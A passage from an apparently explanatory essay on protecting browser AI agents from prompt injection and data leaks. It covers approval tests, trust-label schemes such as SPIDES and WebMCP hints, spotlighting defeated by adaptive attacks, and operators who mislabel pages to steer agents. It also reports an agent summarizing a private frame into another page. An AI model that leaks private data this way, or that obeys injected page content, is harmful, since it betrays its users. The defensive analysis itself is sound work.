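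In the researchers' tests, an ideal user approved every request in runs without attacks and, in runs with attacks, refused every request the attacker had influenced. For attacks that supplied false data, the researchers used another language model to decide whether the attacker had influenced a request. A real user would find it hard to tell. If the agent has read forty reviews and asks to buy a laptop, the request looks the same whether the reviews were honest or one of them misled the agent.

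Finally, robust declassification treats the agent's own mistakes as the user's wishes. In Wang and colleagues' test of leaks without an attacker, BrowserOS summarized a private frame and typed the summary into the surrounding page. SPIDES would also allow this if both sites were on its list of trusted sites and the agent had read only trusted text. But it would probably catch some leaks that SOPGuard misses. For example, an agent that had read both the union's member list and an event page would need approval to click a registration option, unless the event site was on the trusted list.

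### Who would label the web

Some labels for agents already exist in WebMCP, an interface Google is testing in Chrome that lets sites offer named functions to agents. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to set an "untrustedContentHint" on functions that return users' posts or outside data, and a "consequentialHint" on functions that book travel or transfer money. These hints cover roughly the same concerns as SPIDES, but they apply to functions rather than to the elements of an ordinary page.

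How well a label protects the user depends on the software that acts on it. Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests that people who build agents encode the functions' output in base64 and instruct the model not to obey anything in it. This is spotlighting, which adaptive attacks have defeated. The same label could instead trigger a fixed rule, as labels do in SPIDES.

Some operators may also have reasons to label dishonestly. According to the draft minutes of *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), a session at W3C, the web's main standards body, one participant said that a publisher who doesn't want AI agents on its site would mark all its articles as untrusted and all its advertisements as trusted. Another argued that hints help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs to find only one sensitive element and can do so without hints. A third objected that a browser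 can't tell honest hints from malicious ones, and later gave the example of a shop that labels the real price as unsafe and steers agents to a "safe" button with a higher price. The argument for hints seems right for honest sites, but neither UCM nor SPIDES protects users from a dishonest operator they have chosen to trust.

Nikolić and colleagues compare trust labels to Content Security Policy (CSP), a set of rules a site sends to the browser to limit which scripts can run on its pages. The comparison is useful because CSP also requires site operators to do careful work for their users' security, and it has been available for more than a decade. CentralCSP, which measures CSP use, cites an HTTP Archive finding that 21.9% of mobile home pages had such a policy in 2025.

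Many of those policies are weak. Report URI (2026), which sells CSP monitoring, examined 170,057 policies from its June 2026 crawl of the million most popular sites. It found that 46.8% contained "unsafe-inline", a setting that can let the browser run scripts written directly into the page, including ones an attacker has inserted. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* also found that, over ten years of crawls, protections that a hosting company could switch on for its customers spread steadily, while those that needed further work by each site did not. Trust labels might therefore spread fastest if the makers of shop and forum software built them into their standard review and comment sections.

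Zverev and colleagues are more optimistic and compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. But WebAIM (2026), an accessibility organization, reports that the home pages of the top million sites averaged 56.1 detectable accessibility errors in 2026, up from 51 a year earlier. An unlabelled button can make a page hard to use, and someone may complain. But if a site's operator forgets to label reviews as untrusted, the page still works normally, so the operator may not learn of the mistake until an attacker has used it.
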